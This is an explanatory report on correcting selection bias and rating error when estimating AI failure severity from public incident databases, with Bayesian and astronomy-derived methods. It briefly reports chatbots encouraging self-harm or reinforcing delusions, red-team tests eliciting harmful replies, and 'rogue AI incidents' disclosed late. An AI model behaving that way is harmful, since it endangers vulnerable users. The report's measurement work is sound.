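# Estimating how severe AI failures really are from incomplete incident reports

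## What incident databases record and what they leave out

An AI incident database is a public collection of cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Typical entries concern a robotaxi that floodwater swept off a road, a chatbot that allegedly reinforced a user's delusions, or a court filing with invented citations. Policymakers, journalists and researchers use these databases to judge how badly AI systems fail. But a failure is recorded only if someone notices it, someone writes about it, and a person or program files it, which is far more likely for a death than for a botched refund. A tally of entries therefore makes the typical failure look more severe than it is.

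Astronomers have had the same problem for a century, because telescopes detect bright stars more easily than faint ones. If they know how likely a telescope is to detect stars of different brightness, they can use a statistical method to estimate the whole population from a skewed catalogue. The method ought to work for AI failures too, but it would require knowing how likely different kinds of failure are to reach a database, and nobody seems to have measured that.

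### The three main collections

The AI Incident Database began in late 2018 as a project of the machine-learning researcher Sean McGregor, who wanted AI companies to learn from their accidents as airlines do (McGregor, 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). Anyone can submit a published report through a web form, and editors decide whether it describes harm, or near harm, involving an AI system. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that a handful of submitters had each sent in hundreds of reports while most had sent one, and that the busiest were current or former editors. On 10 March 2025 the database held 962 incidents, built from 4,743 reports, nearly all of them press coverage. Since 2023 the editors have also tagged official responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents have one.

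The AI Incident Database has grown quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. *AI Incident Roundup*, the database's periodic digest, counted 108 new entries from November 2025 to January 2026 (Atherton, 2026), and Atherton's August roundup counted 148 from May to July. Entries are numbered in sequence, and the newest on the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page in late September 2026 was number 1697. Its *Large language model developers* page has since listed number 1783.

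That growth is not reliable evidence that failures are increasing. At least fifteen of the 148 entries from May to July concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton says that reports of manipulated media around an election there prompted him to search the local press and work backwards in time. He warns that such clusters partly reflect what he researched and do not measure how often harm occurs. Entries also lag behind events, sometimes by years. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021. The total for any past year therefore keeps rising as editors work through old news.

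The second collection is the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository. Richards and colleagues describe it as containing hundreds of incidents, mainly from news and trade media, with public submissions and editorial review. They consider its core data much like that of the AI Incident Database. AIAAIC is therefore a weak check on that database, since a failure that no journalist covered will probably be missing from both.

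The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs the third database, which works differently. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. A news service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model filters out events that look irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, where harm occurred, or hazards, where harm could plausibly follow. The models then label each article in the same way, and the event gets the most common label. Another model fills in the country, the type of harm and the severity from three of the articles. People can't yet submit cases directly, though the OECD is developing a way to do so. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to enter as a separate event,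 so the monitor can count one failure twice.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 and about 19,660 by 5 December. These totals overstate the number of failures because many hazards are only warnings. One of the newest entries, for example, is a speech in which the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, spoke of catastrophic risks from AI. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor's monthly count of incidents alone peaked at 435 in January 2026. The OECD's software therefore logged more incidents in that month than the AI Incident Database's editors have for all of 2025. Definitions and double counting explain some of the gap, but it also suggests that a database's size depends heavily on who or what collects the entries.

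### What stays out

Companies know the most about their own failures but publish little about them. McGregor blames liability law, because plaintiffs' lawyers can demand a firm's written records of harms in court. Many firms instead collect complaints and bug reports without labelling them as harms. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require companies to report only the most serious or safety-critical incidents to the authorities, and press coverage also favours severe incidents. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would cover a much wider range of events.

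A survey gives a rough idea of how many incidents companies keep private. In the poll of business leaders that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organizations reported AI incidents in 2025, and half of those had between three and five. The survey doesn't represent all the world's firms (it has no respondents from China), and managers may count incidents that a database editor would reject. But if 8% is even roughly right for companies in general, the true number of incidents is far higher than 362 a year.

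Severe failures are more likely to be recorded in incident databases, but they may still be left out or added late. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

Whether an incident gets recorded depends on more than its severity. Stanford HAI notes that the AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some gain attention relative to the rest, some come and go, and some fade. A privacy failure and a deepfake of equal severity may therefore have different chances of making the news, and those chances may change from year to year.

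### Malmquist bias

Malmquist bias is the over-representation of intrinsically bright objects in surveys that detect only objects above a certain apparent brightness. The Swedish astronomer Gunnar Malmquist described it in 1922. A star's apparent brightness falls with the square of its distance, so a star that gives off 100 times as much light as another is visible from 10 times as far away, and hence throughout 1,000 times the volume of space. If the faint stars outnumber the bright ones by 100 to 1 everywhere, the survey will still contain ten bright stars for every faint one. An astronomer who took the catalogue at face value would conclude that most stars are bright.

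With AI failures, severity takes the place of brightness. The invented counts below describe one year.

| Severity | Failures that happen | Share of all failures | Chance of entering the database | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 9,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 9 |
| Moderate | 900 | 9% | 3% | 27 |
| Severe | 100 | 1% | 64% | 64 |
| All | 10,000 | 100% | 1% | 100 |

Every entry in this example is accurate, yet 64% of the entries describe severe failures even though only 1% of all failures are severe.

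The comparison with stars breaks down because physics determines how starlight fades and astronomers can test their own cameras, but no law of nature determines how a journalist's interest fades as harm gets smaller. For an AI failure, "distance" is a mix of language, country, corporate secrecy and luck. An analyst of real incidents does not have the information in the table's fourth column.

### The statistical vocabulary

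The *severity distribution* is how severity is spread over all failures, recorded or not. In the table, it is 90% mild, 9% moderate and 1% severe. The *recorded distribution* is how severity is spread over the database entries alone, which are 9% mild, 27% moderate and 64% severe. The *detection probability* is the chance that a failure with a given severity and other features is recorded, such as 0.64 for a severe failure in the table. The *detection curve* shows this probability as a function of severity.

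The *detected fraction*, written α, is the share of all failures that would enter the database. It is the average of the detection probabilities, weighted by how common each grade is:

α = (0.90 × 0.001) + (0.09 × 0.03) + (0.01 × 0.64) = 0.01

Only one failure in a hundred is recorded, so the overall recording rate, α, is 0.01. A severity grade's share of the entries equals its true share of failures times its detection probability, divided by α. Severe failures are 1% of all failures and have a detection probability of 0.64, so their share of the entries is 0.01 × 0.64 / 0.01, or 64%.

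Inferring failures from database entries calls for Bayesian statistics. A *prior* is what an analyst believes before seeing the data, expressed as probabilities. Suppose she thinks the share of failures that are severe is either 1% or 5%, and gives each a probability of one half. She then draws 20 failures at random from a company's complete internal log and finds no severe ones. The *likelihood* is the probability of that result under each hypothesis. It is 0.99 to the power 20, about 0.82, if the share is 1%, and 0.95 to the power 20, about 0.36, if it is 5%. The *posterior* is her updated belief, found by multiplying prior by likelihood and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. The 1% hypothesis now has a probability of about 0.70. The entries in a public database are far from a random sample of a complete log, so the likelihood for them must also include the chance of detection.

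Records are imprecise as well as incomplete, and a *hierarchical model* handles both problems with three levels. The top level contains the parameters of the population, such as the share of failures that are severe, say 1%. The middle level is the true severity of each failure, such as a loss of $40,000. The bottom level is the noisy record of that failure, such as a newspaper's "about $50,000". The analyst sees only the bottom level and infers the other two.

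A *Poisson process* is a model of events that occur independently of one another at some average rate. If severe failures follow this model and average 100 a year, the count in any one year typically differs from that by about 10. If each failure also has an independent 64% chance of entering the database, the entries form a Poisson process too, with an average of 64 a year. Real entries can fail to be independent. The fifteen Kosovo cases arrived together because one editor went looking for them, so they are hardly fifteen independent pieces of evidence.

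A *Pareto distribution* describes quantities with a few enormous values, as financial losses often have. The share of failures above *s* times the minimum severity is *s* to the power −*a*, where *a* is the *tail index*. If the minimum loss is $10,000, one failure in 100 costs more than $1 million when *a* = 1, but only one in 10,000 does when *a* = 2. A small error in the tail index therefore causes a large error in the estimated share of disasters, and a database that over-represents severe failures leads to an underestimate of the index.

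Astronomers routinely use hierarchical models that include the probability of detection. For example, gravitational-wave detectors pick up mergers of heavy black holes from much farther away than mergers of light ones, so astronomers use such a model to estimate how common each mass really is. Applying this method to AI incidents is still a proposal, and no published work appears to have tried it.

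### Who would use the answer

Insurers, regulators and developers would all have a use for a corrected estimate, but they would not ask it the same question.

An insurer that covers AI failures can count the claims its customers file, but to set a price it also needs to know what share of failures are severe. If a severe failure costs $1 million and 1% of failures are severe, severe losses add $10,000 to the expected cost of each failure. An insurer that used the 64% from the database would set its price to cover $640,000 per failure instead, which would probably be too expensive for most customers.

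A regulator is more likely to ask for the number of severe failures in a year, because that is the harm it has to prevent or prepare for. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) points out that traditional risk assessment needs both the likelihood and the severity of a harmful event, and that policymakers cannot estimate either with confidence for many emerging AI risks. A raw count of entries is least inaccurate when used to estimate the number of severe failures. In the table, the database holds 64 of the 100 severe failures, so the count is off by a factor of about one and a half, while the severe share is off by a factor of 64.

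Developers have reason to care about the *number of failures never recorded*, since nobody has asked them to fix those faults. The table shows 9,900 such failures, of which 36 are severe. Developers also have their reputations to consider. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, McGregor said that without good government statistics, even the most responsible company will take the blame for harm caused by the least responsible one.

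The three questions also differ in how much an analyst must know to answer them. Suppose every detection probability in the table were half as large, and the database still held the same 100 entries. The severe share would still be 1%, so the insurer's answer would not change. But there would be 200 severe failures instead of 100, and 19,900 unrecorded failures instead of 9,900. The insurer needs to know only how much more likely a severe failure is to enter the database than a mild one. The regulator and the developer need the actual probabilities, which are much harder to obtain.

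## Defining the failure, the severity scale and the population

With real entries, it is hard for an analyst to tell where one failure ends and the next begins, and to grade each one correctly. The table of 10,000 invented failures left out both difficulties. Before doing any statistics, she has to decide what counts as one failure, which severity scale to use and which population to study. She also needs to know how often the people or programs that grade the entries make mistakes.

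### What counts as one failure

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to count the conversations in which a US user came to a chatbot for support and it encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They had a language model search the AI Incident Database. It found 12 matching entries for 2025 and estimated how many such conversations each one covered. The estimates total between 10,014 and 110,025.

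The gap arises because the entries describe different kinds of things. Six concern individuals who died by suicide, harmed themselves or thought about doing so. Three describe safety tests in which testers got chatbots to give harmful replies. The other three are composite stories: a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on the platform Character.AI, an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. The OpenAI statement and the assessment of characters account for nearly all of the count.

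The same search of the OECD's monitor gave 77 matches for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues removed composite stories and duplicates, which left three cases with four people harmed. Extrapolating from OpenAI's usage figures, they estimate that the true number of conversations is about 4 million. So the number of failures for one kind of harm in one country and one year could be three, 12, tens of thousands or 4 million.

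Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, pooled the three main databases into 9,001 incidents. They counted each harmful event or continuing episode once, together with any lawsuits and investigations that followed it. This rule works well for a car crash but less well for some of the cases that Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, describe from their own editing. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families. It is unclear when officials began using the algorithm, and the harm went on long after the accusations, because many children went into foster care. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as one per family. A popular chatbot raises the same difficulty, because it can fail thousands of people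 in nearly the same way.

The choice of what counts as one failure affects the severity distribution as well as the total. Suppose a billing bot overcharges 10,000 customers by $20 each, and the company's log also contains 100 other failures, 10 of which cost more than $100,000. If the overcharging counts as one failure of $200,000, then 11 of 101 failures cost more than $100,000, or about 11%. If each overcharged customer counts as a separate failure, the share is 10 of 10,100, or about 0.1%.

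The episode is usually the better unit for the method in this report. Journalists and editors cover and file each episode as a whole, so the detection probability applies to the episode. A Poisson process also requires independent events, and 10,000 overcharges from one bug are far from independent. Counting by episode makes the number of people harmed part of the severity. An insurer who pays customers one by one can still calculate a figure per customer if the analyst has recorded how many people each episode affected.

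Such a model should exclude composite stories, because they offer no single event to grade, though they may still be useful as outside evidence about the total. It should also exclude safety tests if the analyst is studying harm that happened.

### Money, casualties and grades

Money is the most convenient scale. It is continuous, it allows a Pareto distribution, and a loss of $2 million is twice a loss of $1 million. But few reports include a figure. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page summarises 100 incidents classified by hand by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Only 12 involve financial harm. Deaths are easier to verify, but people died in only eight incidents, so counting deaths would score the other 92 as zero.

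Grades are attractive because they can cover any kind of harm. CSET had two annotators classify each incident independently, and colleagues then reviewed the results. These are the grades, with shortened definitions.

| CSET grade | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor inconvenience or expense, easy to remedy | 46 |
| Minor | Limited damage to property, society, politics or civil liberties | 19 |
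| Moderate | Injuries but no deaths, or a material effect on such interests | 12 |
| Severe | A few deaths or grave injuries, or significant regional or national disruption | 6 |
| Critical | Many deaths, or serious national or global disruption | none listed |

Another 16 incidents are "unclear", which brings the total to 99. The page never lists more than five values for a field, so the one missing incident may be critical.

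From "minor" upwards, CSET's definitions include harm that nearly happened, so a car that almost kills a pedestrian can get the same grade as one that does. Of the 100 incidents, 15 were near misses, and for 44 the annotators could not tell whether harm had occurred. An analyst who defines severity as the size of the harm caused has to exclude the near misses. CSET's later taxonomy separates actual harm more carefully, but the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page shows no overall severity grade.

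The largest set of severity ratings comes from the MIT AI Incident Tracker. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, the company Arcola AI runs a language-model pipeline that rates every incident in the AI Incident Database from 1 to 5, separately for 13 kinds of harm. The original ten kinds come from CSET. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the tracker, has published numerical definitions of the five grades that it wrote for an expert survey on future risks.

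| Grade | Direct financial loss | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Under $10,000 | No injuries, or minor ones |
| 2 Minor | $10,000 to $1 million | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths |
| 3 Substantial | $1 million to $100 million | 1 to 99 casualties |
| 4 Severe | $100 million to $10 billion | Up to 1 million deaths |
| 5 Catastrophic | $100 billion or more | Over 1 million deaths |

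Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the 1,498 incidents in the tracker as of 10 June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 had grade 1 and ten had grade 5. If the tracker uses the same dollar bands as the survey, ten AI incidents each cost at least $100 billion, which is very hard to believe. Either the bands differ or some of the ratings are wrong. Errors in fewer than 1% of the incidents would be enough to produce all ten.

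MIT also gives grade 1 to incidents with no reported harm of the relevant type, so the group of 1,166 includes both small losses and cases with no loss.

A study of self-driving cars shows how much the scale matters. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) graded 75 incidents using the tracker's field for national-security impact. It rated 33 negligible, 39 minor, three substantial and none severe, even though the 75 include well-known fatal crashes involving Tesla in 2016 and Uber in 2018. A single death would be "severe" on CSET's scale and "substantial" on MIT FutureTech's. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the field probably reflects regulatory or social impact more than physical harm.

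### Cut points

Statisticians usually treat each failure as having a true severity on a continuous scale, which *cut points* divide into grades. If F(c) is the share of failures with severity below c, and grade 3 runs from c₂ to c₃, then the share in grade 3 is F(c₃) − F(c₂).

The dollar bands set three of the four cut points, at $10,000, $1 million and $100 million. The analyst has to choose the last one because MIT FutureTech's definitions leave a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. If she chooses $10 billion, the cut points are a factor of 100 apart. If losses above $10,000 also follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 0.5, the share of failures beyond each cut point falls by a factor of 100 to the power 0.5, which is 10. Grades 2 to 5 then hold 90%, 9%, 0.9% and 0.1% of these failures. With a tail index of 1, the share would fall by a factor of 100 each time. Conversely,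 given unbiased counts per grade, she can estimate the tail index from how fast they fall.

Most kinds of harm have no such numbers. On MIT FutureTech's scale for differential treatment, for example, grade 1 covers anything up to "noticeable bias" and grade 2 covers clear to systemic discrimination, but nobody knows how far apart the two grades are. An analyst can still pick a convenient curve for the severity distribution and set the cut points to match the counts, but the resulting distances between grades are meaningless.

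With purely verbal grades, an analyst can hope to estimate the share of failures in each grade but not a tail index, because different severity distributions can fit the same grades equally well. CSET's 83 incidents with a listed grade are an example. If severity follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cut points at 0.14, 0.78 and 1.46 give exactly the right number of incidents in each grade, and "minor" and "moderate" are about equally wide. If severity follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, cut points at 0.81, 1.53 and 2.63 fit just as exactly, but "moderate" is one and a half times as wide as "minor". More incidents would not help to choose between the two distributions.

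Giudici and colleagues make a similar point when they decline to treat the steps between grades as equal. Abraham and colleagues assigned their grades weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50. This is a reasonable way to explore the data, but any total then depends on the weights.

### Why different harms may need separate distributions

MIT's tracker lets users sort incidents by their highest rating in any category. Having one severity per incident is simpler, but this method treats a privacy breach affecting up to a million people and an accident with 99 casualties as equally severe, since both are grade 3 on MIT FutureTech's scale. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), which introduced the rating tool, explicitly does not claim that a grade means the same thing in different categories.

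Severity is also distributed very differently across kinds of harm. MIT's *Harm Severity* page reports only one incident with direct environmental damage above grade 1. Giudici and colleagues found that ratings for toxic or malicious content lean furthest towards the upper grades. A single distribution for all kinds of harm would mostly reflect their mix in the database, which depends on which harms are detected.

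A better approach is to give each kind of harm its own severity distribution. Some kinds will have only a handful of entries above grade 1, too few to estimate much. A hierarchical model can help by assuming that the tail indices, or the grade shares, of different harms are similar to some degree. It estimates that degree from the data and uses the harms with many entries to inform the estimates for those with few. The analyst has to defend the judgement that, for example, environmental damage resembles fraud in this respect.

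### A minimum severity, a period and a class of systems

The number of AI failures in a year depends on how small a failure can be and still count. A chatbot that misspells a name has failed, and so has a map that adds a minute to a journey. Suppose 10,000 failures a year cost at least $10,000 each, and losses follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1 down to $1. Lowering the minimum loss to $100 raises the count to 1 million, and lowering it to $1 raises the count to 100 million. The number of failures that cost more than $1 million stays at 100, but their share of the count falls from 1% to 0.0001%.

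A vague minimum is therefore good enough for a regulator who wants the number of severe failures, but not for an insurer who wants the share of failures that are severe or a developer who wants the number of unrecorded failures.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets a clear minimum for reporting crashes that involve automated driving systems. As Mengesha and colleagues describe the rule, a company must report a crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash involved any of several outcomes, such as an airbag deployment, a tow-away or a hospital stay. The agency's data contain 1,021 such incidents for 2025. The count would be higher for the same cars on the same roads if the rule also covered scratched bumpers.

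For the tracker's ratings, the bottom of grade 2 is a natural minimum because it excludes incidents with no reported harm. It also leaves a much smaller sample, with at most 332 of the 1,498 incidents remaining for direct financial harm.

An analyst should define the period by when the harm began, because the filing date depends on the database's editors. The start date is often missing, however. Allmendinger and colleagues had it for only 1,036 of the 1,901 incidents they compared with company filings, and used the database's date for the rest. The period should also have ended some time ago, because reports arrive late. Abraham and colleagues found an average reporting delay of 170 days for self-driving cars, so in December 2026 an analyst would do better to study 2025 than 2026.

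Finally, the analyst must decide which systems and which causes to include. The word "failure" suggests a malfunction, but the tracker's largest category is malicious actors, with 567 incidents. Safety problems, failures and limitations of the AI system itself account for 314. A deepfake scam in which the software worked as the scammer intended may belong in a study of harm but not in a study of reliability.

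Mengesha and colleagues suggest a template that makes most of these decisions explicit: how many events of a stated kind occur, among stated subjects with a stated exposure, in a stated time? With a minimum severity added, a question might read: among customers of US companies who used a customer-service chatbot, in how many episodes that began in 2025 did the chatbot's errors cost customers at least $10,000 in total?

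### How often raters disagree

Even with clear definitions, two people who read the same reports may choose different grades. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that measured this. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports of ten incidents and rated each incident for ten kinds of harm, giving 100 pairs of ratings. They worked separately, followed the same instructions as the language models, and could use only the reports.

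MIT measured their agreement with *quadratic weighted kappa*. To calculate it, one squares the difference between the two ratings in each pair, so that a gap of one grade counts as 1, two grades as 4 and three grades as 9. The next step is to work out the average squared difference that would arise by chance, if each reviewer used the grades as often as before but scattered them at random over the incidents. Then

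κ = 1 − (observed average squared difference) / (average squared difference expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewers' kappa was 0.31, so their squared disagreement was 69% of what chance would produce. By the usual convention, that is only "fair" agreement.

Kappa can be low even when reviewers agree on most incidents. Suppose two reviewers each give grade 1 to 90 incidents out of 100 and grade 2 to the other ten. They agree on 84 of the ones and four of the twos, or 88 incidents in total. They would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is only 0.33. When one reviewer chooses grade 2, the other agrees only four times in ten, and agreement on that higher grade is what matters to an analyst who cares about severe failures.

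The figure of 0.31 is rough because it comes from only ten incidents. The ten ratings of each incident are also not independent, since a vague report makes all of them harder. MIT chose the incidents to cover every category of risk, so they may be harder or easier to rate than typical entries.

After rating separately, the reviewers discussed their differences and agreed on a consensus, and MIT compared eight language models' ratings with it. On severity, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 most clearly exceeded the reviewers' agreement with each other, which was 0.31, and Claude Opus 4.6 also reached it. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because a consensus should contain fewer slips than one person's first attempt and so should be easier to agree with than a second reviewer.

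MIT also ran each model three times on the same incidents. Across all the classification tasks, Opus 4.6 repeated its answer 94% of the time and Haiku 4.5 69%. A consistent answer can still be wrong, and averaging several runs won't remove an error that a model makes every time.

Earlier spot checks by Mylius suggested that roughly 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two grades away from a human's, more often for qualitative harms than for countable ones. Severity seems unusually hard to rate. When Allmendinger and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label incidents by risk type, by who was harmed and by which company was involved, its kappa against a human was 0.92. The two studies differ in many ways, but an analyst can probably trust the tracker's harm-type labels more than its severity ratings.

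### Putting rating error into the model

Rating error moves incidents from common grades into rare ones. Suppose a company detects and logs every failure, and its log contains 900 mild, 90 moderate and 10 severe ones. The following invented probabilities describe how a reviewer grades them.

| True grade | Rated mild | Rated moderate | Rated severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
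| Moderate | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Severe | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 |

The reviewer will label about 30 failures severe, of which nine are really mild, 13 or 14 are moderate, and eight are severe. The log will therefore appear to contain about three times as many severe failures as the ten it really has, even though the reviewer rarely mistakes a mild failure for a severe one. Rating severe failures too low can't offset this, because there are only ten of them. The highest-rating rule makes the problem worse, because if each of 13 categories has an independent 2% chance of being rated too high, the chance that at least one is too high is 23%.

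Language models may bias severity ratings differently. MIT warns that they sometimes use only a narrow band of the scale, which would pull their ratings of severe failures towards the middle.

This table can go into the bottom level of the hierarchical model. Let πₖ be the true share of grade k and Mₖⱼ the probability that a failure of grade k receives rating j. The probability of rating j is then the sum of πₖMₖⱼ over all grades k. Fitting the model to the observed ratings gives estimates of the true shares. In the example, an analyst who knew the table exactly could recover 900, 90 and 10 from the expected ratings. If vague reports are more common for mild failures, adding a column for "unclear" ratings is safer than dropping them.

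If she measures severity in money, she can derive the whole table from the cut points and one number, the typical error in reported losses. Suppose reports are off by a factor of about three, or more precisely that the logarithm (base 10) of the reported loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 around the true value. A failure that really cost $500,000 then has a 27% chance of being reported at more than $1 million and moving up a grade. For a $50,000 failure the chance is about 0.5%, so misratings are most common among failures whose true cost is near a cut point.

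For verbal grades, the table has to come from incidents that at least three reviewers have rated. With five grades there are 24 unknowns: four independent shares, and four independent probabilities in each of the table's five rows. If two reviewers have the same error probabilities, their paired ratings provide only 14 independent frequencies, however many incidents they read. Adding a third reviewer with those error probabilities raises that to 34, which is normally enough if the three make their mistakes independently. Their mistakes may not be independent, because all three would be reading the same incomplete press reports.

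The MIT pilot is therefore far from providing the table, although MIT plans a larger study. Until then, an analyst can put a prior on each row, centred near Mylius's 20%, and check how much the estimated share of severe failures changes when she assumes larger or smaller errors.

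## Correcting the estimate when the chance of detection is known

A table of rating errors helps correct the entries in a database, but it can't account for failures that were never recorded. Correcting for those is simplest when the analyst knows exactly what determines whether a failure is recorded. Nobody knows this for the public AI databases, but banks often know it for their own loss records. Luo, Shevchenko and Donnelly explain in *Addressing the Impact of Data Truncation and Parameter Uncertainty on Operational Risk* (2007) that banks typically record losses from failed processes, people and systems only above a fixed amount, which was €10,000 or less for most banks in a 2002 exercise.

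Astronomers worked out the general method, which also handles noisy measurements. Loredo (2004) derived it for surveys of small bodies beyond Neptune in *Accounting for Source Uncertainties in Analyses of Astronomical Survey Data*. Mandel, Farr and Gair (2019), who know of no correct solution before Loredo's, build up the same likelihood from simpler cases in *Extracting distribution parameters from multiple uncertain observations with selection biases*. Their steps apply directly to failures.

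### Perfect measurement and a complete log

Let *s* be the severity of a failure and λ the parameters of the population, such as the tail index or the share of failures in each grade. Then p(s | λ) is the probability of severity *s* in that population. (For money it is a density, so one multiplies it by the width of a narrow band to get a probability.) If the log is complete, the severities are exact and the failures are independent, the likelihood of *n* failures is a product:

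L(λ) = p(s₁ | λ) × p(s₂ | λ) × … × p(sₙ | λ)

The earlier calculation for 20 failures from a company's log, 0.99 to the power 20, was a product of this kind.

### Adding a detection rule

Now suppose the log contains only failures that satisfy a known rule, such as a loss above $100,000. The detected fraction α then depends on the population, because a population with more severe failures has more that satisfy the rule:

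α(λ) = ∫ P(recorded | s) p(s | λ) ds

This is the same weighted average as before, with an integral in place of the sum over grades. For a yes-or-no rule, P(recorded | s) is 1 for every failure in the log, so the likelihood becomes

L(λ) = [p(s₁ | λ) / α(λ)] × [p(s₂ | λ) / α(λ)] × … × [p(sₙ | λ) / α(λ)]

We divide by α because the probabilities of everything that could appear in the log must add up to one, and without the division they add up only to α.

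To see why α matters, suppose a log records every severe failure and nothing else, and has 50 entries. Let π be the share of all failures that are severe. Without α, the likelihood is π to the power 50, which is highest when π is 100%. But α equals π in this log, so each entry contributes π/π = 1, and every value of π above zero fits equally well. This is correct, because all 50 entries would have been severe whatever the share was.

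Luo and colleagues give the same formula for bank losses, where α is the share of losses above the reporting threshold.

### Adding measurement error

In practice the analyst has only a noisy record *d* of each failure. Let p(d | s) be the probability of that record when the true severity is *s*. Since the true severity could have been any of several values, she averages over them:

L(λ) = product over all entries of [∫ p(dᵢ | s) p(s | λ) ds] / α(λ)

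When severity is recorded in grades, the integral becomes the sum of πₖMₖⱼ over k, with Mₖⱼ taken from the table of rating errors. The detected fraction must also account for these errors. It is the probability that a random failure from the population produces a record that is included.

In an invented example, a company has 1,000 failures, 900 mild and 100 severe. One in ten mild failures produces a report that looks severe, and one in five severe failures produces a report that looks mild. An editor files every report that looks severe and a random tenth of those that look mild.

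| True severity | Failures | Filed, looks severe | Filed, looks mild | Chance of being filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 900 | 90 | 81 | 0.19 |
| Severe | 100 | 80 | 2 | 0.82 |
| All | 1,000 | 170 | 83 | 0.253 |

The database has 253 entries, and 67% of them look severe. For a candidate share π, the model implies that the fraction of entries that look severe is

[0.1 × (1 − π) + 0.8 × π] / [0.19 × (1 − π) + 0.82 × π]

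The denominator is α. If π is 50%, the formula gives 89% of entries as severe, which is more than the 67% observed. If π is 10%, it gives 67%, so the estimate is correct.

### Why an entry's own detection probability drops out

The numerator for each entry does not include the probability of detection, even though a severe failure has an 82% chance of being filed and a mild one only 19%.

This is because the editor decides whether to file a report by reading it. Once the analyst has the report, knowing the true severity wouldn't help her predict whether the editor would file it. If the rule is yes-or-no, the probability of filing is 1 for every report in the database. If the editor files some reports at random, the probability may be lower, but it is still the same for every value of π. Each of the 83 entries that look mild multiplies the likelihood of every hypothesis by 0.1, so the same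 hypothesis still fits best.

Mandel and colleagues assume a yes-or-no rule for filing. Essick and Fishbach (2023), in *DAGnabbit! Ensuring Consistency between Noise and Detection in Hierarchical Bayesian Inference*, showed that the factor also cancels when filing is random, provided the chance of filing depends only on the data. If filing depends on the true harm in a way the record does not capture, the factor does not cancel and the likelihood needs another form.

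Loredo explains the same point with a detector that counts photons and reports an object when the count exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is five, an object of a certain brightness produces four photons on average, and the detector counts seven. The Poisson probability of exactly seven is 0.060. Calculating it in two stages gives the same result. The probability of detection, meaning any count above five, is 0.215. The probability of seven, given detection, is 0.060 / 0.215 = 0.277. Multiplying the two gives 0.060 again, because the detection probability cancels.

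None of this removes α. The detected fraction describes the whole population, so it changes with λ and has to stay in the likelihood.

### Two common mistakes

P(recorded | s) is the chance that a failure of true severity *s* is recorded, which is 0.19 or 0.82 in the example. Mandel and colleagues warn about two formulas that put this chance in the wrong place.

One incorrect formula uses ∫ p(dᵢ | s) P(recorded | s) p(s | λ) ds for each entry. It includes the detection factor P(recorded | s), which should have cancelled, and omits the division by α. People arrive at it by reasoning that an entry requires both a failure and a detection, and then treating the detection and the contents of the record as independent.

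The other formula has the same extra factor but does divide by α. It is correct only when there is no measurement error.

Applied to the 253 entries, the methods give very different answers.

| Method | Estimated share of severe failures |
|---|---|
| Correct likelihood | 10% |
| Correct for rating error, ignore selection | 82% |
| Extra detection factor, no α | 100% |
| Extra detection factor, divided by α | 51% |

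So someone who adds the extra factor and forgets α does worse than someone who ignores selection altogether.

An analyst could arrive at 51% by a natural but faulty shortcut, which is to correct the entries for rating error first and then divide by the detection probabilities. The first step estimates that 82% of the entries are really severe, but only 82 of the 253 are, or 32%. The estimate is too high because it assumes that one in ten mild failures looks severe. That rate holds for all mild failures, but the editor preferred reports that looked severe, so 90 of the 171 mild failures in the database look severe, which is more than half. Essick and Fishbach warn that, in general, an analyst cannot fit the recorded distribution first and divide out the selection afterwards unless measurement error is small or detection hardly varies.

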